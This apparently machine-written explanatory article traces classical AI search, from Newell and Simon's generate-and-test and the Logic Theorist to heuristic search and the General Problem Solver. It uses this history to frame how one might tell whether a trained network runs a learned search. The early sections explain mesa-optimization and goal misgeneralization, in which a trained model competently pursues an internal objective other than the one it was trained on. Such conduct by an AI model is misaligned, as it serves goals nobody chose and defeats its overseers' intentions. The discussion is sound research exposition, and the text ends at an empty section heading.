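# Generate-and-Test, Heuristic Search and the Definition of Learned Search

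## What search means, and why its definition matters for trained networks

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by producing possible answers and examining them until one is good enough, as route planners and chess programs do. The term is narrower than in everyday speech because it covers only computation inside the problem solver. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in the section *3.1 Problem Solving as Search*, distinguishes it from a robot lifting cushions to look for keys and from looking something up on the Web.

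Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the classical theory of search between the 1950s and the 1970s. They described a problem as a test together with a way of generating candidates to test. In 2019 a group of AI safety researchers used a similar idea to ask whether a neural network trained for some task might come to run a search of its own, aimed at a goal that nobody chose. Answering this requires a definition of search that applies to a system whose inner workings no programmer wrote.

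### Choosing a route

Suppose a driver asks a navigation program for the fastest route from home to a hospital across a river.

A *candidate* is an item that the program produces and may keep, reject or return. Here it is a route, or the first stretch of one. The *generator* is the part of the program that produces candidates. It takes a stretch of route, looks up the roads that lead out of the last junction, and produces a longer stretch for each one, skipping one-way streets that run the wrong way.

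The program then needs a way to judge what it has produced. A *test* is a pass-or-fail check of whether a candidate solves the problem, such as whether a route ends at the hospital. Nearly every candidate fails, and failing doesn't show how close the route came. An *evaluation function* gives each candidate a score instead. A common choice, which the same textbook uses in *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, is the straight-line distance from the end of the route to the destination, where lower is better. It is hard to search without such guidance because the number of routes grows so quickly. With three exits at every junction, there are 59,049 routes ten junctions long and about 3.5 billion twenty junctions long.

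The *objective* is what the search is ultimately meant to satisfy or maximize. For this driver, it is the least travel time. Another driver might want the shortest route, the one that uses the least energy, or the cheapest after tolls and fuel. Distance is usually the easiest of these to work with because maps already contain it and roads seldom change length, whereas time depends on traffic and weather.

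A candidate can score well on the evaluation function but poorly on the objective. Suppose the driver reaches a junction where Mill Street leads to a point 300 metres from the hospital, on the wrong side of the river, and Bridge Road leads to a point 900 metres away, at the only bridge. A program that always extends the candidate with the lowest straight-line distance will choose Mill Street. If Mill Street then turns and follows the river, the program will keep following it while it stays within 900 metres of the hospital. *3 Searching for Solutions*, from an older edition of the textbook, describes this weakness, in which a path looks promising because it seems close to the goal but keeps getting longer.

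The perfect score would be the true number of minutes remaining, but calculating it would require already having found the best way to the hospital. An evaluation function has to rely on information that is easy to get, and more accurate scores usually take more work to compute.

Search is necessary because recognizing a solution is often much easier than constructing one. For example, anyone can see that a route ends at the hospital. The textbook's extreme case is public-key encryption, where we know the space of possible keys and can test whether a key is right, but no person or computer can find the right one in a realistic time.

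### What training produces

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a weight, which is its strength, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. Training sets the weights. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The usual method is gradient descent, which works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover the procedures that trained networks use, notes that people specify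 how models learn but not what they learn. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but they don't write the procedure by which the finished network gets from input to output, because a large model has billions of weights and nobody knows in advance which values would work.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a small example of such a procedure. The researchers forced most of the weights in their language models to be zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a string in Python, a programming language, with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. A handful of components did this. An early layer detects the opening mark and its kind, and a later layer copies that kind to the end of the string. These components still worked after the researchers removed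 the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the components' few connections.

The model stores a mark and copies it. This procedure came from training, but it is not a search, because the model never tries one mark, scores it, and then tries the other. On a different task, training might have produced a procedure that does try out options. That would be a *learned search*, meaning a search procedure that training produced inside a model and no programmer wrote. It is much harder to tell which kind of procedure a large network contains. The models in OpenAI's study are far smaller than leading ones, and even in them large parts of the computation remain unexplained.

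### Why it matters whether a network searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained model a *mesa-optimizer* if it itself searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper uses *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, to mean one level down instead of up. The training process, usually gradient descent, is the *base optimizer*, and the objective the model uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*.

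The safety worry is that the two levels can have different objectives. Training favours models that do well by the programmers' chosen measure on the examples they supplied, but it does not copy that measure into the model. If another objective leads to the same behaviour on every training example, training cannot distinguish between the two.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and the doors in every training maze happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door or fail to do anything useful. More troublingly, it might reliably go to the red objects. A system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective may pursue that objective competently even where it differs from the one used in training,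 because the system's ability to search carries over to the new maze along with the wrong objective.

Search matters mainly because it is more adaptable than a memorized habit would be. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the argument with an agent that plans using two internal models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates how rewarding each outcome is. Better predictions would normally help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if its reward estimates are systematically biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

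Researchers have produced agents that behave like the one in the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place could miss the coin when it was moved and navigate capably to the wrong position. This is good evidence that an agent can be capable and still pursue the wrong goal, but weak evidence about search, because an agent with a trained habit of heading for one side of the screen would behave in much the same way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems, and added that in realistic settings a wrong goal may often just make a system fail.

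The link from search to competent pursuit of the wrong goal rests more on argument than on experiment. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system which searches has enough structure for one to expect a coherent objective, but they conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Later work still uses the idea of mesa-optimization. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, treats it as a structural problem and gives reasons to expect it, including that a compact search procedure can replace an enormous table of answers.

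Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on what it computes internally, so observing its behaviour cannot settle the question. Researchers have to examine its internal computation and know what would count as search. In *Searching for Search*, an essay from their time at the AI company Conjecture, NicholasKees and janus (2022) accept some standard algorithms as clear cases of search but report disagreement about whether evolution and gradient descent also qualify. They also discuss the image classifier, a network that discards irrelevant detail from a picture layer by layer until it reaches a single label. If search means any narrowing of many possibilities to one, the classifier is searching, and the term no longer identifies anything worrying. A definition that requires going through a list of complete solutions is too narrow, because it excludes systems that work on pieces of a problem,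 like a chess player who looks first for threats.

### Four questions to put to an algorithm

One way to make the definition more exact is to take algorithms whose workings are fully known and ask the same things about each.

1. What produces the candidates? In the navigation program it is the step that looks up the exits from a junction. A driver who has made the trip a hundred times simply turns left at the church, and no alternative ever comes up. Whatever that driver is doing, it involves no generator.

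2. Is the scoring separable from the producing? The program's owner could replace straight-line distance with estimated minutes and leave the road lookup alone. Separation can also be partial. If somebody rewrites the generator so that it never proposes streets on the wrong bank, some of the judging now happens during production, and no change of score will bring Mill Street back.

3. Does the score determine what the process keeps or returns? A screen at a bus stop may show "42 minutes" beside the only route there is. It displays a score, and the score changes nothing. The same trap awaits anyone who looks inside a network. NicholasKees and janus warn that a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to read some feature off a network's internal activity, can pick up a quantity that merely correlates with whatever the network really uses.

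4. Does the process return the item it scored, or does it score that item only to judge something else? A visitor choosing between two hotels might work out the quickest way from each to a conference hall. The visitor scores routes, but books a hotel. Chess programs raise the same issue, since a program may score positions many moves ahead and then play a single move.

An algorithm fits the *generate-and-evaluate template* when it produces candidates, scores them, and keeps or returns them according to the score. The hotel case also fits, although the routes are only a means of comparing the hotels. This difference matters for the 2019 definition, in which the system looks for the elements that score high, because someone reading that definition quickly will picture a process that scores what it returns.

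### Resemblance and descent

The template suggests two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the 2019 definition resembles the classical theory, since both involve a range of possibilities, a way of going through them, and a standard for picking out the good ones. This claim is about form, and readers can check it by comparing the two accounts.

The other claim is that Hubinger and colleagues derived their definition from Newell and Simon's work. Similarity cannot establish this historical claim, which would need a citation, an acknowledgement, or a traceable line of works in between. The similarity could have arisen without any borrowing from the originals, since the pattern has long been textbook material and a person can also extract it from the algorithms directly. NicholasKees and janus do something like this when they survey familiar examples of search and observe that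 these tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine what comes next.

The claim that the two accounts resemble each other is the one that matters for trained networks. If they share a form, then even if neither influenced the other, a difficulty in the older account, such as explaining where a good generator comes from, may well arise in the newer one too.

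## Generate-and-test: a problem as a test and a generator

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture of October 1975, Newell and Simon said that stating a problem means specifying a test, which picks out solutions, and a generator, which produces potential solutions. Solving the problem means using the generator to produce something that passes the test. Newell and Simon called a candidate a *symbol structure*, meaning an expression made up of symbols, such as an equation or a chess position written in notation.

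On this definition, people have a problem when they know what they want but their generator does not produce it straight away. The driver who always turns left at the church has no problem, because the first thing that comes to mind is the answer.

In chess, anyone who knows the rules can test a position for checkmate and list the legal moves. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players and programs generate legal moves and judge them by approximate measures, which are often wrong.

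### The puzzle in Plato's *Meno*

Newell and Simon offered their definition as an answer to an old puzzle. In Plato's dialogue, Meno asks Socrates how he will inquire into something he does not know, what he will put forward as the thing to look for, and how he will recognize it if he comes across it. Plato answered with his theory that people who seem to discover something are really recollecting it from a previous existence.

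Meno's puzzle arises only if knowing a thing is all or nothing. Separating the test from the generator shows that someone can know how to recognize an answer without yet knowing the answer. Suppose a cyclist buys a second-hand lock without its four-digit code. The cyclist still knows what to look for (a code that opens the lock), how to produce possibilities (count up from 0000), and how to recognize the right one (the lock opens). This answers each of Meno's questions without requiring the cyclist to have known the code before. Newell and Simon accepted that some information comes from memory, but argued that a problem solver can also extract new information from the task itself, as the cyclist does with each pull on the lock.

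This answers only part of Meno's puzzle. The dialogue is about what virtue is, and there is no agreed procedure that accepts correct definitions of virtue and rejects the others. Searching for such a procedure would require another test, which would raise the same puzzle again. Newell and Simon described their statement as approximate. It explains how people can look for something they would recognize, but not how they come to recognize it.

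### The Logic Theorist

The definition summed up twenty years of work on programs. The first was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation. They had begun with chess and wanted something simpler. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), they tried geometry and then settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Simon worked through the method by hand on 15 December 1955. In later rehearsals, his wife, his children and some graduate students acted as the program's components.

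The first proof by machine came on 9 August 1956. It was of theorem 2.01 in *Principia*, which states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The program had five axioms, which are formulas that it could use without proof, and a definition by which "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q". The proof takes three lines:

1. One axiom is "(p or p) implies p".
2. Putting not-p in place of p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
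3. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p", so line 2 becomes "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which is the theorem.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It went through the axioms and earlier theorems and tested whether some substitution would turn one of them into that theorem. This was enough to prove theorem 2.01. When no substitution worked, the program generated a new formula to prove instead. To prove q by *detachment*, it looked for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and made p its new subproblem. To prove "p implies r" by *chaining*, it looked for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and made "q implies r" its new subproblem. It then tested each subproblem in the same way.

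Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, published in February 1957, that the program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones in the book, including those it had failed to prove, so the 38 proofs don't show that it could derive the chapter from the axioms alone. It also found a shorter and more direct proof of theorem 2.85 than the book's. Simon showed this proof to Russell, who was delighted.

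Newell and Simon later insisted, in a passage that Laird and Rosenbloom quote, that discovering a proof is not a deductive process. Every line of a finished proof has to follow the rules of logic, but the person or program looking for it may try a theorem that leads nowhere, drop it, and try another.

### The naive procedure and its assumptions

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, began his account of search from the remark that anyone with a means of checking proposed solutions can solve a problem by testing all possible answers. He called a problem *well-defined* if it comes with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. In one sense, he wrote, all such problems are trivial, because a blind search through every possibility will eventually find a solution if there is one. The whole procedure takes a few lines:

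```
function generate_and_test(generator, test):
    while generator has another candidate:
        candidate = next candidate from generator
        if candidate passes test:
            return candidate
    return "no solution found"
```

The generator produces candidates, and a separate piece of code tests them. The test result determines what the procedure returns, and the item returned is the same one that was tested. A failed test does not affect which candidate comes next.

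If there are N candidates and one solution, and the order of generation is unrelated to which candidate is the solution, the procedure needs (N + 1)/2 trials on average. The cyclist with 10,000 possible codes should therefore expect to try about 5,000, or 10,000 if he or she dials codes at random and forgets which ones have failed.

Minsky's second remark was that this always takes far too long to be practical. He estimated that searching every path through the game of checkers would involve some 10^40 move choices, and chess some 10^120. He wrote that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to finish the chess calculation. Faster hardware therefore could not replace guiding the generator with the programmer's prior knowledge and the results of earlier trials.

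Speed aside, the naive procedure works only under certain assumptions. One is that the problem solver can recognize a solution with little enough computation to repeat the test for every candidate. Whether this holds can depend on what the candidates are. A chess program can recognize checkmate quickly, but if the candidate is an opening move and the test is whether it wins against every defence, the test itself requires an enormous search.

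A second assumption is that the generator covers the space, meaning that it eventually reaches a solution if one exists. Newell and Simon gave the example of solving an equation by producing numbers and substituting them, which they would not call intelligent. Take 7x + 3 = 5x + 14, whose solution is 5.5. A generator that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on will never reach it, and the procedure will run forever without any sign that something is wrong. The generator can reach it by taking the positive fractions in batches, first those whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then those that add up to 3, and so on. Each batch is finite, and 11/2 is in the batch for 13. Adding the fractions after the whole numbers would not work, because the whole numbers never run out.

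The Logic Theorist had a gap of this kind. Its makers explained that it could not possibly prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", although the theorem is true. When a program like this finds no proof, the cause may be its generator.

The remaining assumption, independence, is that the test's result depends only on the candidate and not on how the generator reached it. If the test is correct, a bad generator can then waste time or miss a solution, but it cannot cause a wrong answer, because every candidate the procedure returns has passed the test. A wrong test can cause a wrong answer because nothing else checks the candidates.

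A later version of the Logic Theorist shows what can go wrong when the test is not independent of the generator. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, restored and ran both the 1956 program, which had only ever been run by hand, and a version that Einar Stefferud published in 1963 for teaching. They found mistakes in Stefferud's chaining methods, so his program does not always produce valid proofs. It relied on the rules that generated a proof to make it valid, and those rules were wrong. A separate check of every line in the finished proof would have caught any invalid proof. Building such rules into a generator spares the program many hopeless candidates, but without a separate test, nothing catches the errors that a faulty rule introduces.

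### Simon's safe

Minsky wanted results obtained along the way to guide the search. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave an example of how much this can shorten a search. A safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings, so there are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. Someone who tries them blindly should expect to go through about half, or 5 × 10^19.

Now suppose the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The safecracker can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there, and go on to the second. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so all ten take about 500. At one trial a second, opening the safe takes about 1.6 trillion years without the clicks and a little over eight minutes with them.

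The clicking safe takes fewer trials to open because the clicks give a separate result for each dial, although both safes have the same number of combinations and the same number that open the door. The total number of trials is the sum of the trials for each dial. The door of the silent safe gives one result for all ten dials together, so a combination with nine correct settings fails in the same way as one with none, and the numbers of possible settings for each dial have to be multiplied.

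If a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, divided into k equal groups, and it clicks only when every dial in a group is correct, opening it takes about k × 100^(10/k) / 2 trials on average.

| Dials in each group | Groups | Average trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 × 10^19 | 1.6 trillion years |
| 5 | 2 | 10^10 | about 320 years |
| 2 | 5 | 25,000 | about 7 hours |
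| 1 | 10 | 500 | just over 8 minutes |

A single extra click, halfway along the row of dials, already cuts the work by a factor of five billion.

This works only if the parts are independent. A click from the third dial means that its setting is right whatever the others show, so the safecracker never has to touch it again. If the right setting for the third dial depended on the fourth, the safecracker could not settle one before the other. The safecracker also has to act on the clicks. Someone who works down a printed list of complete combinations will hear clicks but save no trials. Minsky made the same point about a device that can tell which of two trials is better. However well it compares them, the device alone does not improve on exhaustive search, because something must also use its results to choose the next trials.

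A clever safecracker has no advantage over a dull one on the silent safe. Newell and Simon made the general point that if solutions are scattered at random, and no information would let any generator do better than random search, one problem solver can be luckier than another but not more intelligent.

Simon thought ordinary problem solving was closer to the clicking safe. People looking for a proof check each new expression for signs of progress, pursue it if they find any, and otherwise abandon it. He compared these partial results to the stable intermediate forms from which evolution builds complex organisms. He credited the safe example to D. P. Simon and noted that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, had called this kind of selectivity "selection by components".

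These numbers may not carry over fully to evolution or problem solving. Simon warned that the safe example might exaggerate the savings in evolution, because it assumes that all arrangements are equally likely. For problem solving, the bigger difference is that a click is always reliable, whereas most signs of progress can mislead, as straight-line distance did at Mill Street.

### Pass-or-fail tests and satisficing

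The clicks break the test into smaller tests, but each is still pass-or-fail. A dial is either at its correct setting or not, just as a formula either follows from the axioms or doesn't. If several candidates would pass, the naive procedure returns the first one it tries. A test of validity accepts both Whitehead and Russell's proof of theorem 2.85 and the Logic Theorist's shorter one, without accounting for people's preference for the shorter proof.

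Many decisions have no natural line between passing and failing, so the person deciding has to draw one. Simon used the word *satisficing* for setting a level in advance and accepting the first option that reaches it. An SFI Press commentary on his later work connects the idea with his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon proposed that people have limited mental capacities and live in a very complex world, so they look for solutions that are good enough instead of maximizing their utility, as economists had assumed they do.

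Suppose someone is selling a car. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between £4,000 and £6,000, and buyers who are turned down do not come back. A seller who will take £5,000 or more accepts half of all offers, so a sale takes two offers on average, and the average price is £5,500. A seller who holds out for £5,900 accepts one offer in twenty, so the average price rises to £5,950, but a sale takes twenty offers on average. A seller who insists on £6,100 never sells the car. In their lecture, Newell and Simon noted, when discussing how to judge the success of heuristic search, that low aspiration levels can guarantee success and high ones can guarantee failure.

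Satisficing uses the naive procedure with the test "is the score at least as high as the level?" and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. The procedure uses an offer's price only to check whether it reaches the level. With the level at £5,000, offers of £5,100 and £5,900 both pass, and the seller takes whichever arrives first. Getting the highest offer would require a different procedure, because the seller can't tell from one offer alone whether a higher one will follow.

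## Problem spaces and heuristic search

Basic generate-and-test produces complete candidates, such as lock codes or offers for a car, and tests whether each one passes. But many answers, such as proofs, routes and plans, consist of steps. A problem solver can build such an answer one step at a time and judge it before finishing it.

Newell and Simon described this with a *problem space*, the set of situations that a problem solver can represent, and *operators*, the steps that turn one situation into another. *Problem Solving* (Burns and Vollmeyer, 2000) lists three components: the starting situation, the operators, and a test for whether a situation is a solution. The test works as before, but the generator now makes each new candidate by applying an operator to something it made earlier.

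### Three discs and three pegs

The Tower of Hanoi is a small example. Three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move all three to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A situation is an arrangement of the discs, and an operator moves the top disc of one peg to another peg. The discs on each peg are always ordered by size, so a situation depends only on which peg each disc is on. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations.

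The shortest solution takes seven moves:

| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | Discs on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | small, medium, large | – | – | 0 |
| 1. Small to C | medium, large | – | small | 1 |
| 2. Medium to B | large | medium | small | 1 |
| 3. Small to B | large | small, medium | – | 0 |
| 4. Large to C | – | small, medium | large | 1 |
| 5. Small to A | small | medium | large | 1 |
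| 6. Medium to C | small | – | medium, large | 2 |
| 7. Small to C | – | – | small, medium, large | 3 |

The full list of moves is a candidate that passes the test. The first three moves are an unfinished candidate. They free the largest disc to move to peg C, though they look like no progress because they leave that peg empty.

According to *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012), Newell and Simon's key hypothesis was that people solve unfamiliar problems by imagining the outcome of a move, judging it, and going back if it looks bad. In *Human Problem Solving*, an article on the state of their theory in 1970, Simon and Newell accordingly distinguished the task from the problem space, which is one solver's way of representing the task.

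The size of the space is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is. Four discs have only 81 arrangements, yet Simon and Newell reported that adults don't find the puzzle trivial, and that most people find five discs, with 243 arrangements, very difficult. From recordings of people thinking aloud, they estimated that a person gets through about ten situations a minute. At that rate, a space of a few thousand situations is in practice too large to search in full, so success depends on needing to visit only a small part of it.

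### How fast the tree grows

The possible sequences of moves form a *search tree*. The starting situation is its root, each operator adds a branch, and the points where branches begin or end are *nodes*. In the puzzle, only the small disc can move at the start, to either of two pegs. Nearly every other arrangement allows three moves, two for the small disc and one for a larger disc. There are 1,086 legal sequences of seven moves, and only one solves the puzzle. Many of the others return to an earlier arrangement. A program can drop the repeats if it records the arrangements it has reached, but in a large problem space that record may not fit in memory.

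Newell and Simon gave the general rule. If every node has B branches, there are B nodes after one step, B × B after two, and B^D after D steps. B is the *branching factor* and D is the *depth*. Adding up all the levels gives

1 + B + B^2 + … + B^D = (B^(D+1) − 1) / (B − 1).

With B = 10 and D = 6, the total is 1,111,111 nodes, a million of them on the last level. Each further level adds about nine times as many nodes as all the earlier levels together. The next table gives the number of nodes on the last level and, for the larger numbers, the time needed to examine them at a million nodes a second.

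| Branching factor | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million (1 second) |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 9.8 million (10 seconds) | about 9.5 × 10^13 (3 years) |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10^10 (just under 3 hours) | 10^20 (3.2 million years) |

With ten branches at every node, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three levels deeper in the same time. Halving the branching factor from ten to five makes the last level about a thousand times smaller at depth 10 and about a million times smaller at depth 20. For deep problems, leaving out poor branches therefore helps far more than a faster computer. According to Simon and Newell, the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches to find its more difficult proofs, whereas a brute-force search would have had to examine a number of possibilities with hundreds or thousands of digits.

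### Choosing a node and a direction

A program that cannot follow every branch has to decide which node to continue from and which operator to apply there. Newell and Simon's classical answer to the first question is *best-first search*, which continues from the node that appears closest to the goal. Their answer to the second is *means-ends analysis*, which finds a difference between the current situation and the goal and picks an operator relevant to reducing it. A program can use either method without the other. The Logic Theorist had the rudiments of best-first search, while the first well-known program to use means-ends analysis combined it with a form of depth-first search, which follows one branch down before going back to try another.

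Both methods depend on *heuristics*, which are information or rules that usually reduce search but do not guarantee a solution. Suppose a best-first program measures closeness in the Tower of Hanoi by counting the discs on peg C. The last column of the first table shows the problem with this measure. The program readily makes the first two moves because each leaves one disc on C. If it discards repeats, it then has three arrangements to choose from. One is the correct next step and the other two are detours, but all three have the same score because peg C is empty in each.

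Newell and Simon called such techniques *weak methods*. A problem solver uses them when it lacks the knowledge to avoid search altogether, and they usually slow the growth of the tree without stopping it.

### The General Problem Solver

Means-ends analysis played its largest part in the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Simon and Shaw created in 1957 and that Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, presented to other researchers. As Ohlsson summarizes it, the program works as follows:

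1. It finds an important difference between the current situation and the goal.
2. It looks this difference up in a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference.
3. It chooses one of those operators.
4. It applies the operator.
5. It repeats the process until no differences remain.

Sometimes the chosen operator does not fit the current situation. Making it fit then becomes a *subgoal*, and the program works on the subgoal in the same way.

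In the Tower of Hanoi, suppose the program treats the position of the largest disc as the most important difference. That disc is on A and should be on C, so the relevant operator is to move it there. The other two discs are in the way, so getting both onto B becomes a subgoal. The medium disc cannot go to B until the small one is off it, and the small disc has to go to C to leave B free. The small disc can move at once, which gives move 1. The program can then carry out the steps it had put off, moving the medium disc to B, the small disc to B, and the large disc to C. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, and the same reasoning produces the last three moves, completing the solution without any wrong branches.

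LibreTexts' *Means–Ends Analysis* gives a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs n: move n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the n − 1 discs on top of it. If n discs take T(n) moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which comes to 2^n − 1. Four discs take 15 moves and five take 31.

The program succeeds in this example largely because it deals with the largest disc first. A program that began with the smallest would immediately put it on C, then have to take it off again to get the medium disc there. Someone has to supply this kind of knowledge. Ohlsson makes a similar criticism of the table of differences and operators, which people had to rewrite for each type of task, making the program less general than its name suggested.

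It was also less successful as a theory of how people think. Ohlsson cites a 1974 study by Greeno of a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. People solved it in short runs of forward moves and did not build up stacks of subgoals. By then, Simon and Newell already regarded means-ends analysis as a special case of more general ways to extract information from a problem. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still wrote that means-ends analysis could serve as a general characterization of human cognition. Greeno's result is hard to reconcile with that claim if Anderson meant the method as the General Problem Solver used it.

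### Is reducing a difference a kind of evaluation?

The General Problem Solver fits the generate-and-evaluate template poorly. In the example with the discs, the program found a difference, looked up an operator and applied it. It never produced two arrangements and compared their scores.

Simon and Newell nevertheless counted this as evaluation. They held that an evaluation need not be a number and can apply to an operator as well as to a node. They used differences to evaluate both. A node that differs less from the goal than earlier nodes did represents progress, and the remaining difference suggests which operator to try. Ohlsson separates these uses. In his terms, the problem solver uses a *preference* to select an action before knowing its outcome, and an *evaluation* to judge the outcome and decide whether to continue or back up.

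Ohlsson's distinction is more helpful for deciding what counts as search. A thermostat also compares the current state with a desired one and selects the action that reduces the difference, but it never evaluates an alternative. A system that only follows preferences may not be searching either, however complex it is.

The General Problem Solver did more than this. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of its record for a logic problem that required turning one expression into "(Q or P) and R". At one point the program tried to make part of its expression fit rule 5. This produced a new subgoal, which the program rejected because it was no easier than one it already had. It then tried rule 6 and obtained "(P or Q) and R". P and Q were still in the wrong order, so it applied rule 1, which swaps them, and finished.

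The program rejected the subgoal by generating it as a candidate, judging its difficulty and dropping it. This fits the template, although the candidate was a subgoal and not a finished proof. Choosing among several operators from the table can also fit if the program ranks them, because the operators are then candidates, even though the program hasn't scored the states they lead to. But if the difference triggers the one operator listed for it, the comparison is part of the generator. Finding that a trained network compares its current situation with a goal is therefore not enough to show that it searches. A researcher would also need to find alternatives and show that the comparison affects which of them the network keeps.

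### The heuristic search hypothesis

In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon proposed heuristic search as a general law for *physical symbol systems*, their term for machines that store and transform symbols. They counted both computers and people as such systems. According to their *heuristic search hypothesis*, such a system represents solutions as symbol structures and solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". They based the hypothesis on experience with programs and research on human thinking, and did not claim to derive it from other principles.

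Burns and Vollmeyer object that the idea of search has been useful for describing problem solving but makes no testable predictions. The criticism is fair for the general idea, because a theorist can describe almost any behaviour afterwards as a path through some problem space. Simon and Newell reported a related complaint, that the theory explained behaviour only once somebody had specified the space, and they admitted they had only fragmentary answers about where problem spaces come from.

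A particular space with a particular heuristic does make predictions. Simon and Newell's example is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Trying five a minute would take about a month, but many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes. A good heuristic is to work on the column with the fewest unknowns. In the last column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In another column, O + E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and there is a carry into that column. Since T is 0, E must be 9.

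People who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly the order this heuristic predicts. The result supports Simon and Newell's account of how people solve this kind of sum, but it is weaker evidence that problem solving in general consists of search. As they noted, the heuristic finds six of the letters without trial and error, so most of the work involves no branching.

### The argument for serial search

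Newell and Simon also argued that search is effectively *serial*, meaning that it proceeds one step at a time. Any real problem solver can carry out only a limited number of processes in a given time. If it can do only a little in each short interval, they reasoned, we might as well regard it as doing one thing in each. Allocating its limited resources then amounts to deciding what to do next, and they held that intelligence consists in making that decision wisely.

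Newell and Simon explicitly set aside systems that could search the nodes of an exponentially growing tree in parallel, taking no longer on each new level than on the last, however many nodes that level had. Such a system would not need to choose between branches. They believed that this excluded no real computer or person working on a real task.

The arithmetic supports their claim about scarcity. With ten branches at each node, a million processors get only about six levels deeper than one processor does in the same time. But a system with a million processors need not search as a serial one would. It can examine every node on the sixth level at once, without choosing between them or following one line, abandoning it and going back for another. The argument shows that large trees force every real system to be selective, but not that every real system is in effect serial.

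Simon and Newell found that a system's resources affect how it searches. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had observed that chess players follow one line of moves until they can judge the resulting position, then return to the starting position and follow another. Simon and Newell attributed this habit to people's small short-term memory, which they put at about seven symbols. MATER, a program for finding checkmates, didn't have this limit. It kept a list of positions and repeatedly continued its search from the most promising one, which seemed to be much more efficient. They added that a parallel system might search quite differently from a serial one.

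Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture included an example of parallel search. HEARSAY, a program for understanding speech, searched at the same time among possible sounds, words, grammatical structures and meanings, and each search could use what the others had found. The assumption that search is serial therefore suited most of the systems they studied, but a separate argument is needed to show whether it suits neural networks, which carry out many operations at once.

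### Recognition in place of search

Newell and Simon denied that the hypothesis implies that more search shows more intelligence. They noted that the chess programs of their day sometimes searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. In their view, a task is a problem because a solver without the relevant knowledge would need a great deal of search. Someone who knows algebra solves 7x + 3 = 5x + 14 by subtracting 5x, subtracting 3 and dividing by 2. Each step leads to the next, so the branching factor is one.

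Chess masters owe much of their skill to recognition. They have stored many patterns of pieces with suitable actions for each, so a glance at the board suggests what to do. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play may require on the order of 50,000 such patterns. They thought experiments were needed to find out whether recognition could do as much in other fields.

Recognition can work together with search or replace it. A player who recognizes a pattern, thinks of two good moves and compares their consequences is still searching, with a very selective generator, while a player who makes the first move the pattern suggests is not searching. An observer who sees only the moves may be unable to tell which player is searching, just as behaviour alone cannot show whether a trained network searches.

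### Changing the problem space

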